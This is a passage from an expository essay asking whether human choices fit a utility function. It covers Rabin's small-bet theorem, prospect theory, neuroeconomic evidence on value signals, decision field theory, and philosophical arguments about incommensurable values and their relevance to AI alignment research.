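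Michael Birnbaum replied that the test can miss circular preferences. A person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on half the days, and the opposite on the others. She would then choose each option in a pair half the time, so the three proportions would add up to 1.5 and she would pass the test without ever having transitive preferences. Few people are likely to behave like that, so the reanalysis still weakens the evidence for intransitivity considerably. But it keeps preferences transitive by letting a person's ranking change. Modeling the person with three moods takes three utility functions and a rule for how often each one applies.

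### Small bets and large ones

Another objection concerns the shape a person's utility function would need, assuming they have one. Economists usually explain caution about money by saying that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. In mathematical terms, utility u is a concave function of wealth, and its slope u′, the marginal utility of money, falls as wealth rises. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that using this explanation for caution about small bets leads to absurd results.

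Suppose that a person rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would do so at any level of wealth w. Under expected utility, the gain must be worth no more to her than the loss:

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).

Because u is concave, the left side is at least 110 times the slope at the top of the range, u′(w + 110). The right side is at most 100 times the slope at the bottom, u′(w − 100). Putting these together gives

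u′(w + 110) ≤ (10/11) × u′(w − 100).

The two points are $210 apart, so marginal utility falls by at least 1/11 every $210. If she had $5,000 more, an extra dollar would be worth only about a tenth as much to her.

Now let m be the marginal utility of a dollar at her current wealth. The next $210 add at most 210m to her utility, the $210 after that at most 210m × 10/11, and so on. Even an infinite gain adds no more than

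210m × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210m × 11 = 2,310m.

Losses work the other way. The first $210 she loses cost at least 210m, the next $210 at least 210m × 1.1, and each further step at least 1.1 times as much as the last. A loss of $1,680 covers eight steps and costs at least

210m × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,401m.

The loss therefore outweighs any possible gain, so she would have to reject an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a billion dollars. Rabin used a tighter calculation to show that the same is true of a $1,000 loss.

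One reply is that nobody rejects the small bet at every level of wealth. Rabin had written that his theorem assumes nothing about the utility function except concavity. The blogger Deb Frisch objected to this claim. Gelman (2005) likes Rabin's paper but agreed that it also makes a fairly strong assumption about preferences. Its key assumption is that a person is cautious about small bets across a wide range of wealth. An experimenter can't easily check this, since it would mean offering the same person the bet when she is poor and again when she is rich.

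The reply is weaker than it seems, because Rabin's argument does not require the person to reject the small bet at every level of wealth. If she rejects it whenever she has less than $300,000, then at $290,000 she must also reject an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining about $12 million. To avoid this, a defender of expected utility has to claim that many people who reject the small bet would accept it if they were moderately richer or poorer.

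Another reply is that utility may depend on changes in wealth instead of total wealth. The axioms don't specify what the outcomes are, so we can apply them to gains and losses. A person can then dislike losing $100 more than she likes gaining $110, however much money she has. Rabin's steps no longer link her choices at different levels of wealth. Rabin thought that aversion to losses explained why people reject small bets.

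But this reply changes what the utility function describes. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 pounds and then choose between a certain gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. They asked another group to imagine receiving 2,000 pounds and then choose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Both groups faced the same final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84% chose the certain amount, compared with 31% in the second. The same shift appeared in all 19 countries of the replication. A function of final wealth can't account for this shift, and a function of gains and losses can only if we also know what each person counts as the starting point.

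### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory to account for these patterns. It replaces the utility of a person's total wealth with a value v for each gain or loss, measured from a reference point, which is usually the person's current situation. The curve for losses is steeper than the curve for gains. The theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight π(p). In its simplest form, the value of a gamble is

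V = π(p₁)v(x₁) + π(p₂)v(x₂) + … + π(pₙ)v(xₙ).

In the version that Tversky and Kahneman (1992) fitted to people's answers, a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. If we ignore the curvature of v and give both sides of an even bet the same weight, a loss of $100 counts as much as a gain of $225, so the person rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. She also rejects an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2,000, but she accepts if the gain is $2,300, and therefore also if it is $1 billion.

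The decision weights explain the Allais problem. On the curve fitted in 1992, the step from a 99% chance to certainty has about ten times the weight of the step from 10% to 11%. Giving up certainty therefore seems like a large loss in the choice between A and B, while the extra percentage point in C hardly seems to matter.

The theory has its own weaknesses. It was designed around the original Allais pattern and has difficulty explaining why the pattern reverses when probabilities are split evenly. Estimates of its curves also vary so much between studies that values taken from one group can predict another group's choices poorly.

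Prospect theory still assigns a number to each outcome and a number, V, to each gamble. If the reference point stays fixed, a person who always chooses the gamble with the highest V has a complete and transitive ranking of gambles. V is then an ordinal utility function over gambles, although it isn't an average of utilities weighted by probability. The Allais problem therefore shows that many people don't maximise expected utility, but it doesn't show that they lack a scale of value. Preference reversals and changes of reference point are stronger evidence against such a scale, because they can change which of two options a person ranks first.

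### How close is the fit?

Experimenters design problems like Allais's to elicit violations of expected utility, so the violation rates are weak evidence about ordinary choices. In the 19-country replication, expected utility could account for about 44% of the choices on the pairs of questions that Kahneman and Tversky had used against it, and prospect theory for 91%. Part of that gap is due to how the questions were selected, and part is because prospect theory allows every pattern that expected utility allows and several more.

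*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv, Müller and colleagues, 2014) reports a broader test on 1,182 Dutch adults. Each of them divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, with an exchange rate between the accounts that changed from round to round, and a coin toss decided which account would pay out. Suppose someone picks division x when she could have afforded y, and in another round picks y when x would have cost less. Then no utility function that favours more money over less fits both choices.

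The test produces a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the choices contain no contradictions of this kind. A score of 0.9 means that the contradictions would disappear if we counted an option as affordable only when it cost no more than 90% of the budget. The average was about 0.88, so most people came fairly close to maximising something. A one-standard-deviation higher score was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, but this correlation can't establish that consistent choices made anyone richer.

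A high score doesn't show that someone maximises expected utility. The test checks only whether some utility function fits the choices, so a person who breaks the independence axiom can still score 1. Someone who puts everything into the first account every time can also score 1, because a utility function that depends only on that account's payoff fits her choices. But each account is equally likely to pay, so when the second offers better terms, she gives up money for nothing. Choi and colleagues used a stricter version of the score to catch such cases, and people did worse on it.

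Peterson, Bourgin, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) compared the theories directly in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected choices on about ten thousand pairs of gambles, far more than any earlier experiment. They used a computer to search for the best version of each theory instead of fixing the shape of its curves in advance. Expected utility predicted the choices better than average winnings did, prospect theory did better than expected utility, and neural networks with fewer built-in assumptions did better still.

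The largest improvement came from letting a person's evaluation of a gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. This is hard to reconcile with a utility function, which gives each gamble the same number whatever the alternative is. Peterson and colleagues got most of the improvement from a simpler model that switches between two value curves and two weighting curves depending on the features of the pair of gambles. Their models predict what share of a group will choose each gamble, so some of the switching may reflect differences between people rather than changes within one person.

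More recent models can predict choices without assuming a utility function. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It generally predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did. The model is a useful benchmark for how much of human choice is predictable, but we can't tell from a network this large whether a simpler scale of value would explain its success.

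Researchers also disagree about whether departures from expected utility reflect what people want or only how they cope with difficult questions. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea asked people to value lotteries described as 100 boxes of money, one of which would pay out at random, and to value the same boxes when they would receive the average of all 100 for certain. The second task involves no risk and has a correct answer, yet people's valuations were distorted in much the same way. Oprea concluded that many of the patterns behind prospect theory are errors caused by complexity. If so, a person could have a simple utility function and often fail to choose by it.

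Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu disputed this in a 2025 comment. They reanalysed Oprea's data and found that the similarity came largely from participants who had made mistakes on comprehension questions. Those who had understood the task valued the riskless boxes much closer to the correct amount but still showed the usual distortions when valuing lotteries. On their reading, complexity does not explain prospect theory's patterns, and people who understand a gamble may still not value it by its expected utility.

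## Does the brain compute utilities?

Researchers cannot tell from choices alone whether a person has a utility function but applies it badly, or has none. They can test the literal reading more directly by looking for utilities in the brain. For that reading to be true, the brain would have to compute a number for each option, put different kinds of goods on the same scale, and pick the option with the highest number. Activity that merely rises with a person's liking for something is not enough, because it may play no part in the choice, just as someone's heart may beat faster when a better option appears without causing them to choose it.

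### Neurons that follow a monkey's preferences

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from neurons while monkeys chose between two drinks. Coloured squares on a screen showed how much of each drink was on offer, and the monkey chose by moving its eyes. By varying the amounts, they could work out how much of one drink the monkey would trade for the other. In one session, a monkey treated one unit of water as worth about four units of Kool-Aid.

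They recorded 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. The firing of about half of these cells varied with the offers. Fewer than 5% responded to the side of the screen where a drink appeared or to the direction of the eye movement. Some cells responded to the value of one of the drinks on offer, some to the value of the drink the monkey chose, and others only to which drink it chose.

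The monkey values one unit of water as much as four units of Kool-Aid, and two units of water as much as eight. A cell that tracks the value of the chosen drink, rather than its volume, should therefore fire more when the monkey takes six units of Kool-Aid than when it takes one unit of water, and more still when it takes two units of water. In one cell of this type, chosen value accounted for 86% of the variation in firing.

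*The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) found that a cell's response to one drink usually did not depend on which other drink was available. *Integration of Multiple Determinants in the Neuronal Computation of Economic Values* (Raghuraman and Padoa-Schioppa, 2014) found that the value cells also reflected the monkeys' attitude to risk. In people, the evidence comes mostly from brain scans. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a 2023 review that questions the idea of a common scale, reports that the same areas respond to money, pleasant smells and tastes, attractive faces and natural scenery. In one study, activity in one of these areas tracked the rate at which people traded money for attractive faces.

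### What else could the signals be?

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that many neurons' activity correlates with value but doubt that the brain normally computes values in order to choose. By value they mean a number that belongs to an option in itself, on a single scale for all goods. Economists usually claim only that people choose as if they had such numbers. Milton Friedman compared such people to a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he knew the geometry. Hayden and Niv think neuroscientists turned this as-if model into a claim about the brain without enough evidence.

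When an animal is offered something better, it pays more attention, becomes more aroused and moves more vigorously. Cells involved in any of these responses would fire more for better offers even if they did not compute what the offers are worth.

Cells might also encode which option is present. If each cell responds to each option at its own arbitrary rate, some cells will happen to fire most for the best option and least for the worst, others will do the reverse, and many will show no clear relation to value. Hayden and Niv point out that the orbitofrontal cortex contains cells of all these kinds. This explanation works well for experiments with three or four options, but less well for the juice experiments, where each drink came in several amounts, because a cell with arbitrary responses would rarely track value across every drink and amount.

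Another problem is that some cells' responses to a reward depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, cells responded weakly to a reward when the other option was better, but strongly to the same reward when the other option was worse. Because this firing already reflects a comparison between the options, it can't be the number the brain uses to make that comparison.

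The 2007 result suggests the opposite, and *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* suggests how to reconcile the two. Cells rescale their firing to the range of offers, so an extra drop of juice changes their firing more when the largest offer is 3 drops than when it is 10. If the brain compared these signals without correcting for the rescaling, a change in range would shift the monkeys' preferences. The experimenters found no such shift and concluded that the brain makes this correction. But stable preferences also fit Hayden and Niv's view, because a brain that didn't use these cells to compare values would have nothing to correct.

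Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. Suppose a monkey has learned that one picture signals 0.05 ml of juice and another signals 0.10 ml. If its cells encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml shown together for the first time should produce the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml, since the monkey gets the same amount of juice. There is no reason to expect this from cells that only encode which picture is present. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had run this test.

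### Does the activity cause choices?

Researchers have also interfered with the orbitofrontal cortex to see whether choices change. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that weak electrical stimulation disrupted monkeys' comparison of two offers without altering the values they placed on each. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues switched off part of the region. The rate at which the mice traded one juice for another then changed erratically, and their choices became more variable.

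Other experiments conflict with these. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that rats chose normally with the middle part of the region switched off, as they had in earlier work on the outer part. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that animals don't need the region for simple choices whose results they have already experienced. They think it represents the structure of a task, which helps the animal predict outcomes and their value. Yet *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) found that rats did need the region, along with a connected one deeper in the brain.

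The value theory has survived this dispute, and *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) still presents it as a theory of the region with a long record of supporting experiments. The stimulation results make it unlikely that the activity is just a by-product of choosing. But stimulation could also change choices if the cells encoded predictions or relative preferences, so these experiments are better evidence that the region affects choices than that it contains a common scale.

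### Choosing without values

An animal or a person can often choose well without computing what each option is worth. Hayden and Niv's example is the priority heuristic, which compares gambles one feature at a time. In its usual form, a person following the rule first compares the gambles' worst outcomes and takes the gamble with the better worst outcome if the gap is at least a tenth of the largest prize. If the gap is smaller, the person compares the chances of the worst outcomes and takes the gamble with the lower chance if they differ by at least ten percentage points. If the chances are closer than that, the person takes the gamble with the larger top prize.

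In Allais's problem, the worst result is 100 million francs for A and nothing for B. That gap is more than a tenth of the top prize of 500 million, so the rule selects A. C and D have the same worst result, and its chances, 89% and 90%, are too close to decide the choice, so the rule compares the top prizes and selects D. The rule produces the popular pair of choices, A and D, which expected utility can't fit, without giving any gamble a value.

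Animals can also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In one model, called actor-critic, a "critic" estimates how much reward to expect in the current situation as a whole. An "actor" becomes more likely to repeat any action that turns out better than the critic's estimate. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up always pressing the third, with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the four levers. These strengths don't show that the fourth lever is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. The model still requires a common scale for rewards, because the critic adds them up.

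Hayden and Niv cite a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues as evidence that people learn in this way. Participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two other options lost less often. The experimenters then had them choose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second. People tended to choose the one from the second pair, which had been the right choice there. This makes sense if they had learned what to choose, but not if they had learned a stable value for each option. Values learned relative to the alternatives would also explain the result, but the literal reading requires values that don't depend on context.

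### How a preference builds up

Decision field theory keeps a value for each possible result but changes how those values lead to a choice. It addresses one of van Gelder's 1995 complaints, that utility theory has no serious account of deliberation. Expected utility gives an option the same number whether a person decides in a second or an hour, so it can't explain why people hesitate or choose differently when rushed.

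In the theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend (1993) set out in *Decision Field Theory*, attention moves between the things that might happen. Each possibility that comes to mind pushes the person towards one option, and she chooses when her accumulated preference reaches a threshold. A simple version of the rule for options A and B is

P(n) = (1 − s)P(n − 1) + [A(n) − B(n)].

P(n) is the preference for A over B after n steps. A(n) and B(n) are the payoffs of the two options under the possibility she is thinking about at that step, and s is the share of the earlier preference that fades. She chooses A if P reaches the threshold θ, and B if it reaches −θ.

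Suppose she is choosing between the beach and the mountains, and sun and rain are equally likely. The beach is worth 10 in sun and 0 in rain, and the mountains are worth 6 in sun and 5 in rain. She starts with no preference, a tenth of her preference fades at each step, and she happens to think of sun once and then of rain twice.

| Step | She thinks of | Preference for the beach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sun | 0 + (10 − 6) = 4 |
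| 2 | Rain | 0.9 × 4 + (0 − 5) = −1.4 |
| 3 | Rain | 0.9 × (−1.4) + (0 − 5) = −6.26 |

With a threshold of 3, she chooses the beach at the first step, but with a threshold of 6, she keeps thinking and chooses the mountains at the third. The mountains have the higher expected utility, 5.5 against 5. If she is equally likely to think of sun or rain at each step, she chooses the mountains half the time with the lower threshold and about 57% of the time with the higher one. More deliberation makes her more likely to choose the option with the higher expected utility but doesn't guarantee that she will.

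The theory predicts how long people take to choose as well as what they choose. Brain recordings partly support the general mechanism. *The Drift Diffusion Model*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes experiments in which animals judged the motion of dots. Activity in eye-movement neurons rose faster when more of the dots moved together, and it reached the same level just before each decision, as expected if a decision is triggered at a threshold. But the animals were judging what they saw, so the experiments don't show that the brain accumulates utilities when it chooses between goods.

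Even a process that races to a threshold need not fully value each option. Hayden and Niv compare such a process to a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest. Potential sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, but each scout checks only three or four and judges those poorly. The scouts then recruit others, and the swarm settles on a site mainly through this feedback.

Decision field theory doesn't explain where the payoffs come from or how they change, so it leaves van Gelder's other complaints unanswered. It also includes ordinary expected utility as the special case in which attention doesn't fluctuate. As *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* acknowledges, someone could therefore treat the extra steps as the workings of a limited mind that can't calculate expected utility exactly. On that view, the utilities of results are real quantities in the brain, even though the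 person never computes a total for each option.

### Could several systems disagree?

The brain may also value the same option in several ways. Neuroscientists often distinguish between inborn reactions (such as approaching food), habits strengthened by past rewards, and planning, in which a person predicts and evaluates the results of an action. Someone who has just finished dinner might be drawn to a cake by its smell and her habit of having dessert, while her plans for her health count against it.

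According to a proposal on the forum LessWrong, people violate the VNM axioms because three such systems make conflicting valuations and all contribute to choice. On reflection, people might keep the planning system's valuations and reject those of the other two systems. The valuations they kept could resemble a hidden utility function.

Disagreement between the systems would cause violations only if the brain combined them in certain ways. If it added their numbers with fixed weights, each option would have a single total value, and the person's preferences would be transitive. But if each system had one vote, three systems with different rankings could give a person circular preferences, just as three changing moods can make her majority choices circular. Weights that change with hunger or tiredness could also make her choices inconsistent over time.

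Treating the planning system as the source of her real values requires a further argument. A habit of helping strangers might reflect what she cares about better than a plan she made while angry. Hayden and Niv's doubts also apply to the planning system, because neuroeconomists generally associate the common scale with goal-directed decisions that rely on the frontal cortex, including the orbitofrontal cortex.

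### Would a value signal be a utility function?

Even if researchers found a number for each option that determined choice, it might not be a utility in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense. A brain that computed prospect theory's V for every gamble and always chose the highest would have such a number, but its choices would violate the independence axiom in Allais's problem. The monkeys' choices also depend on more than the amounts of juice. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that when experimenters presented two juices in sequence, monkeys favoured the second.

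Researchers could not tell from firing rates alone whether an animal's choices satisfy the axioms. They would also have to test the choices. Suppose a cell fires 10 times a second for one outcome and 30 times a second for another. If its firing rate were a linear function of expected utility, it would fire 20 times a second for an even chance of the two. But a cell that fired 25 times a second could still guide choices that satisfy the axioms, because any increasing function of expected utility ranks gambles in the same order.

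A signal that causes a person's choices might also conflict with her goals. A smoker's brain could assign a high value to a cigarette and lead her to light it, even though she sincerely wants to quit. The signal would explain why she smoked without showing that she valued smoking most.

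## Can everything a person values be ranked on one scale?

Sometimes a person thinks hard about two options and still can't rank them, unlike the smoker who wants to quit, who can say on reflection whether she prefers smoking or quitting. If no ranking exists, the person's preferences violate completeness, the first von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, and no utility function represents them.

### The small-improvement argument

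Suppose a woman has to choose between a job with an orchestra and a job in law. After long thought, she prefers neither. The orchestra then raises its offer by $1,000 a year. She prefers the new offer to the original one, but she still doesn't prefer it to the law job.

This shows that she did not like music and law equally. If she had, transitivity would make her prefer the better-paid music job to law. So she doesn't prefer either music or law to the other, and she doesn't like them equally. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls such a pair a preferential gap.

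Philosophers make the same argument about value. They often call two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz's 1986 example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where a slightly improved legal career would still not be better than the musical one. Ruth Chang later named this the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the version about preferences is older. Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Luce published it in 1958 and credited it to Raiffa, so some of the founders of modern utility theory knew of the problem.

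### Several utility functions instead of one

Numbers can still describe incomplete preferences. Suppose we score each job from 0 to 10 on fulfilment and on security. Music gets (8, 3), law gets (5, 6) and better-paid music gets (8, 4). Better-paid music beats music, because it is equally fulfilling and more secure. Law is more secure than either music job but less fulfilling, so the scores alone don't rank it against them.

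To rank law, the woman needs to know how much each value matters. Let w be the weight of fulfilment and 1 − w the weight of security, so that the utility of a job is

u(job) = w × fulfilment + (1 − w) × security.

Suppose she considers any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable and has no reason to choose one over another. She then has a set of utility functions, one for each weight.

| Job | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
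|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Law | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Better-paid music | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 |

The better-paid music job scores higher than the original music job at every weight, so she prefers it. Law scores higher than both music jobs at a weight of 0.3 and lower than both at 0.7, so she does not rank it against either. If a larger raise brought the music job's security up to 5, she would prefer music to law, because it would score higher at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7.

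Robert Aumann studied preferences of this kind in 1962. He showed that if we drop completeness but keep suitable forms of the other axioms, we can still find one function that gives a higher expected utility to every lottery the person prefers. But a higher number no longer implies a preference. In the table, the function with w = 0.5 puts better-paid music above law, although the woman does not. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of functions avoids this problem. Under their conditions, there is a set U such that

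L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every u in U.

The set can rank gambles even when it doesn't rank their prizes. Caspar Hare described a case like this in 2010. Suppose the law firm also offers a raise, which takes law to (5, 7). Gamble X gives the woman better-paid music on heads and better-paid law on tails. Gamble Y gives her ordinary law on heads and ordinary music on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, she can't rank X's prize against Y's. But both gambles average 6.5 for fulfilment, and X averages 5.5 for security while Y averages 4.5, so every function in her set ranks X higher. Hare also thought that a person in this position should choose X, since it guarantees her a raise.

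### What is the gap?

A set of functions shows where the gaps are but doesn't explain them. Raz thought that the two careers cannot be compared, and that a person with good reasons for each may choose either. On his view, some relationships depend on refusing to compare. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought that people who treat companionship and money as comparable have chosen a life that may be fulfilling in many ways, but have made themselves incapable of companionship. He did not say that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason. Chang objected that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

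In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) also denies that two things must be incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. She argues that they can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose that neither was more creative and that they were not equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless sculptor she calls Talentlessi. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable artists incomparable. If she is right, Mozart is comparable with each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo.

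The argument depends on that claim about small changes, and Chang accepts that the claim sometimes fails. Suppose we call one job better than another only if it is at least as good in both respects and better in one. A music job at (8, 5.9) is then incomparable with law at (5, 6), but a tiny raise to (8, 6) makes it better. Chang therefore limits her argument to cases where we can balance one respect against another. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument still relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Someone could argue similarly that one grain of sand is a heap, because removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

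Ordinary utility functions could not represent parity, because they allow only more, less and equal. A set of functions could not distinguish two options that are on a par from two that cannot be compared. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each option a range of values doesn't capture parity either. Ranges can also lose information that a set of functions keeps. In the table, music ranges from 4.5 to 6.5 and better-paid music from 5.2 to 6.8. Every function in the set gives the better-paid job a higher value, but the ranges overlap, so a rule that requires one range to lie wholly above the other would not rank the two jobs.

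### Could it be ignorance or vagueness?

Some philosophers think that one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the woman doesn't know which. A small raise in one career might then leave her undecided only because she can't tell whether it makes that career the better one. This is plausible for careers, since she can't know how either life would turn out.

Ignorance of which option is better is a less plausible explanation when you choose between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea that you have just tasted. Chang points out that you might find neither tastier, and might still not prefer a slightly more fragrant tea to the coffee. You know what both taste like, and there seems to be no hidden fact about which one you like better.

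Another version of Chang's argument does not rely on anyone's judgment about a particular pair. Suppose that adding one dollar to a career's salary can never change it from worse than another career to better. At some low salary, music is worse than law, and at some high salary it is better, so at some salary in between it must be neither. If the careers were exactly equal at that salary, adding 50 cents would make music better and removing 50 cents would make it worse. A one-dollar increase would then change music from worse to better, which contradicts the assumption, so the careers can't be equal.

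John Broome would question the premise about the dollar. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he argues that incommensurability is just vagueness. His main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student in occupied France, who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving for Britain to join the Free French. If the journey were easy and he could do a lot for France, leaving would be better. If he would probably die on the way, staying would be better. Between these extremes, Broome thinks it is indeterminate which is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

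Broome treats a vague word as a collection of precise meanings, which he calls sharpenings. A claim is definitely true if it is true on all of them. On each sharpening of "better", there is an exact salary at which music becomes better than law. So it is definitely true that some dollar makes the difference, although no particular dollar definitely does. This explains why Chang's premise seems plausible even if it is false.

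The analysis also explains why a raise seems to matter even when it doesn't settle the choice. If we treat the woman's weights as sharpenings, music beats law on the half of them above 0.5, and better-paid music beats law on the three quarters above 0.4. The raise strengthens the case for music but doesn't make it definite.

Broome once made a more ambitious argument, using a principle which implies that if Ireland is definitely not a better holiday destination than France, and France is at least a borderline case of being better than Ireland, then France is definitely better. Luke Elson found a counterexample. He prefers any large country to any that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, and France is only a borderline case of being better than Ireland. But the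 principle implies that France is definitely better, and therefore definitely large. Broome accepts the counterexample and now describes his formal case as inconclusive.

These explanations have different consequences for utility functions. If the gap is only ignorance, the woman may have a single correct function that she doesn't know, and she could treat the weights as uncertain and average over the possibilities. If the gap is vagueness, each sharpening gives a complete ranking, but none of those rankings is definitely hers. A single function would then overstate how precise her preferences are, though it would also be wrong to call her options "incomparable". Neither explanation justifies a person's claim to know her own utility function, the mistake that most worried Yuan.

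### When one value always comes first

Besides incomparability, strict priority among values is an obstacle to a single scale. Some people say that one value always comes first, so that no gain in another could make up for losing any of it. If the woman puts fulfilment first and uses security only to break ties, she has a lexicographic ranking. She prefers a better-paid music career to a worse-paid one, and either to law, so she can rank every pair of these options.

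With whole-number scores up to 10, a utility function can represent this ranking. For example, 100 × fulfilment + security gives 804, 803 and 506. But if fulfilment and security can take any value between 0 and 10, no utility function can represent it. Suppose such a function, u, existed.

At each level of fulfilment f, she prefers a security of 1 to a security of 0, so u(f, 1) is greater than u(f, 0), with an interval between them. At any higher level g, even a job with no security beats every job at level f, so u(g, 0) is greater than u(f, 1). The intervals for different levels therefore never overlap. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so we can give each level of fulfilment a fraction of its own. But we can arrange all the fractions in an endless list, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain every number between 0 and 10. There are therefore more levels of fulfilment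 than fractions, so u can't exist.

Rankings like this are also hard to live by. Suppose the woman ranks gambles by average fulfilment first. She would keep the original music job rather than take a 99.9999% chance of the better-paid music job and a 0.0001% chance of the law job, because any chance of law lowers her average fulfilment. This violates the continuity axiom.

James Griffin distinguished rankings in which any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another from a milder kind, in which enough of one value outweighs any amount of another. People who say they would not give up a friend for any amount of money need only the milder kind, which a single function can represent. Suppose utility is the number of friends plus m/(1 + m), where m is money in millions of dollars. Each friend adds 1, while a billionaire's entire fortune adds less than 1. Someone with this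 utility function would still accept some small risk to a friendship for enough money.

### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have another objection, which applies even to people whose preferences are complete. A preference shows that someone favours one option over another, but not why. People usually have reasons, which they express with concepts such as beauty, honesty and health. Philosophers call these concepts thick because they describe a thing as well as evaluate it, in contrast to thin ones like "better". A utility function is thin too, because it represents only people's preferences and leaves out their reasons.

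Suppose two people both rank a better-paid music career first, a music career second and a law career third, one because he loves performing and the other because she hates offices. The same three utilities fit both people. If an orchestra then offers each a desk job as its manager, their reasons would help us predict whether they will accept, but the utilities wouldn't.

A designer could try to add the reasons back by making utility depend on features such as helpfulness or beauty, as the career example does with fulfilment and security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of this approach but give two reasons why it isn't enough. First, helpfulness isn't a simple feature, because to judge whether an action is helpful, a person has to work out what someone else is trying to do and whether the action brings them closer to it. Second, the formula still assumes that every value trades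 off against every other. Their counterexample is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

An alternative proposal describes decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately under each concept, combines the evaluations as far as she can, and then chooses using the resulting ranking, which may have gaps. The combining stage could be a weighted sum, a lexicographic rule or a requirement that some value stay above a minimum.

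The objection about incommensurable values is more serious for the as-if reading than the objection about omitted reasons. A utility function that omits a person's reasons can still accurately summarise her preferences, and the omission matters mainly when someone extends the function to new options. But if she has no ranking between some options, no single function can accurately summarise her preferences.

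Zhi-Xuan and colleagues direct their criticism at AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers from that field for assumptions about values. It found that 79% of the papers did not define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 90% treated values as measurable and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

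These figures partly reflect how they chose the papers. They started from four influential papers on training language models and other systems with human feedback, and collected work that cited those papers. Much of that feedback consists of people's choices between pairs of outputs, and they acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into this training method. Their judgments about the papers' philosophical commitments are also less reliable than their counts of technical methods. Two readers of the same paper agreed 84% of the time on whether it used utility maximisation, but only 54% of the time on whether it assumed one basic value or several, and 53% on whether its account of values was thin or thick.

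Smart and colleagues also claim that anyone who aligns models by optimising preferences must believe that there is only one basic value. That doesn't follow, because a utility function can have any number of terms, and an engineer can use one to train a model without believing that it describes what people value. The engineer does assume that the training signal can rank any two outputs, but the people who supplied the choices might not be able to.

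### Life, money and forced choices

Defenders of a single scale can point out that people make supposedly impossible comparisons all the time. They accept dangerous work for higher pay and move away from their families for better jobs. Governments trade lives against money whenever they decide which safety measures to fund. Suppose a transport department installs crash barriers that cost $4 million per life they are expected to save, but rejects a design that costs $20 million per life. Its decisions imply that it values a life at somewhere between those two figures, even if its officials say that life has infinite value.

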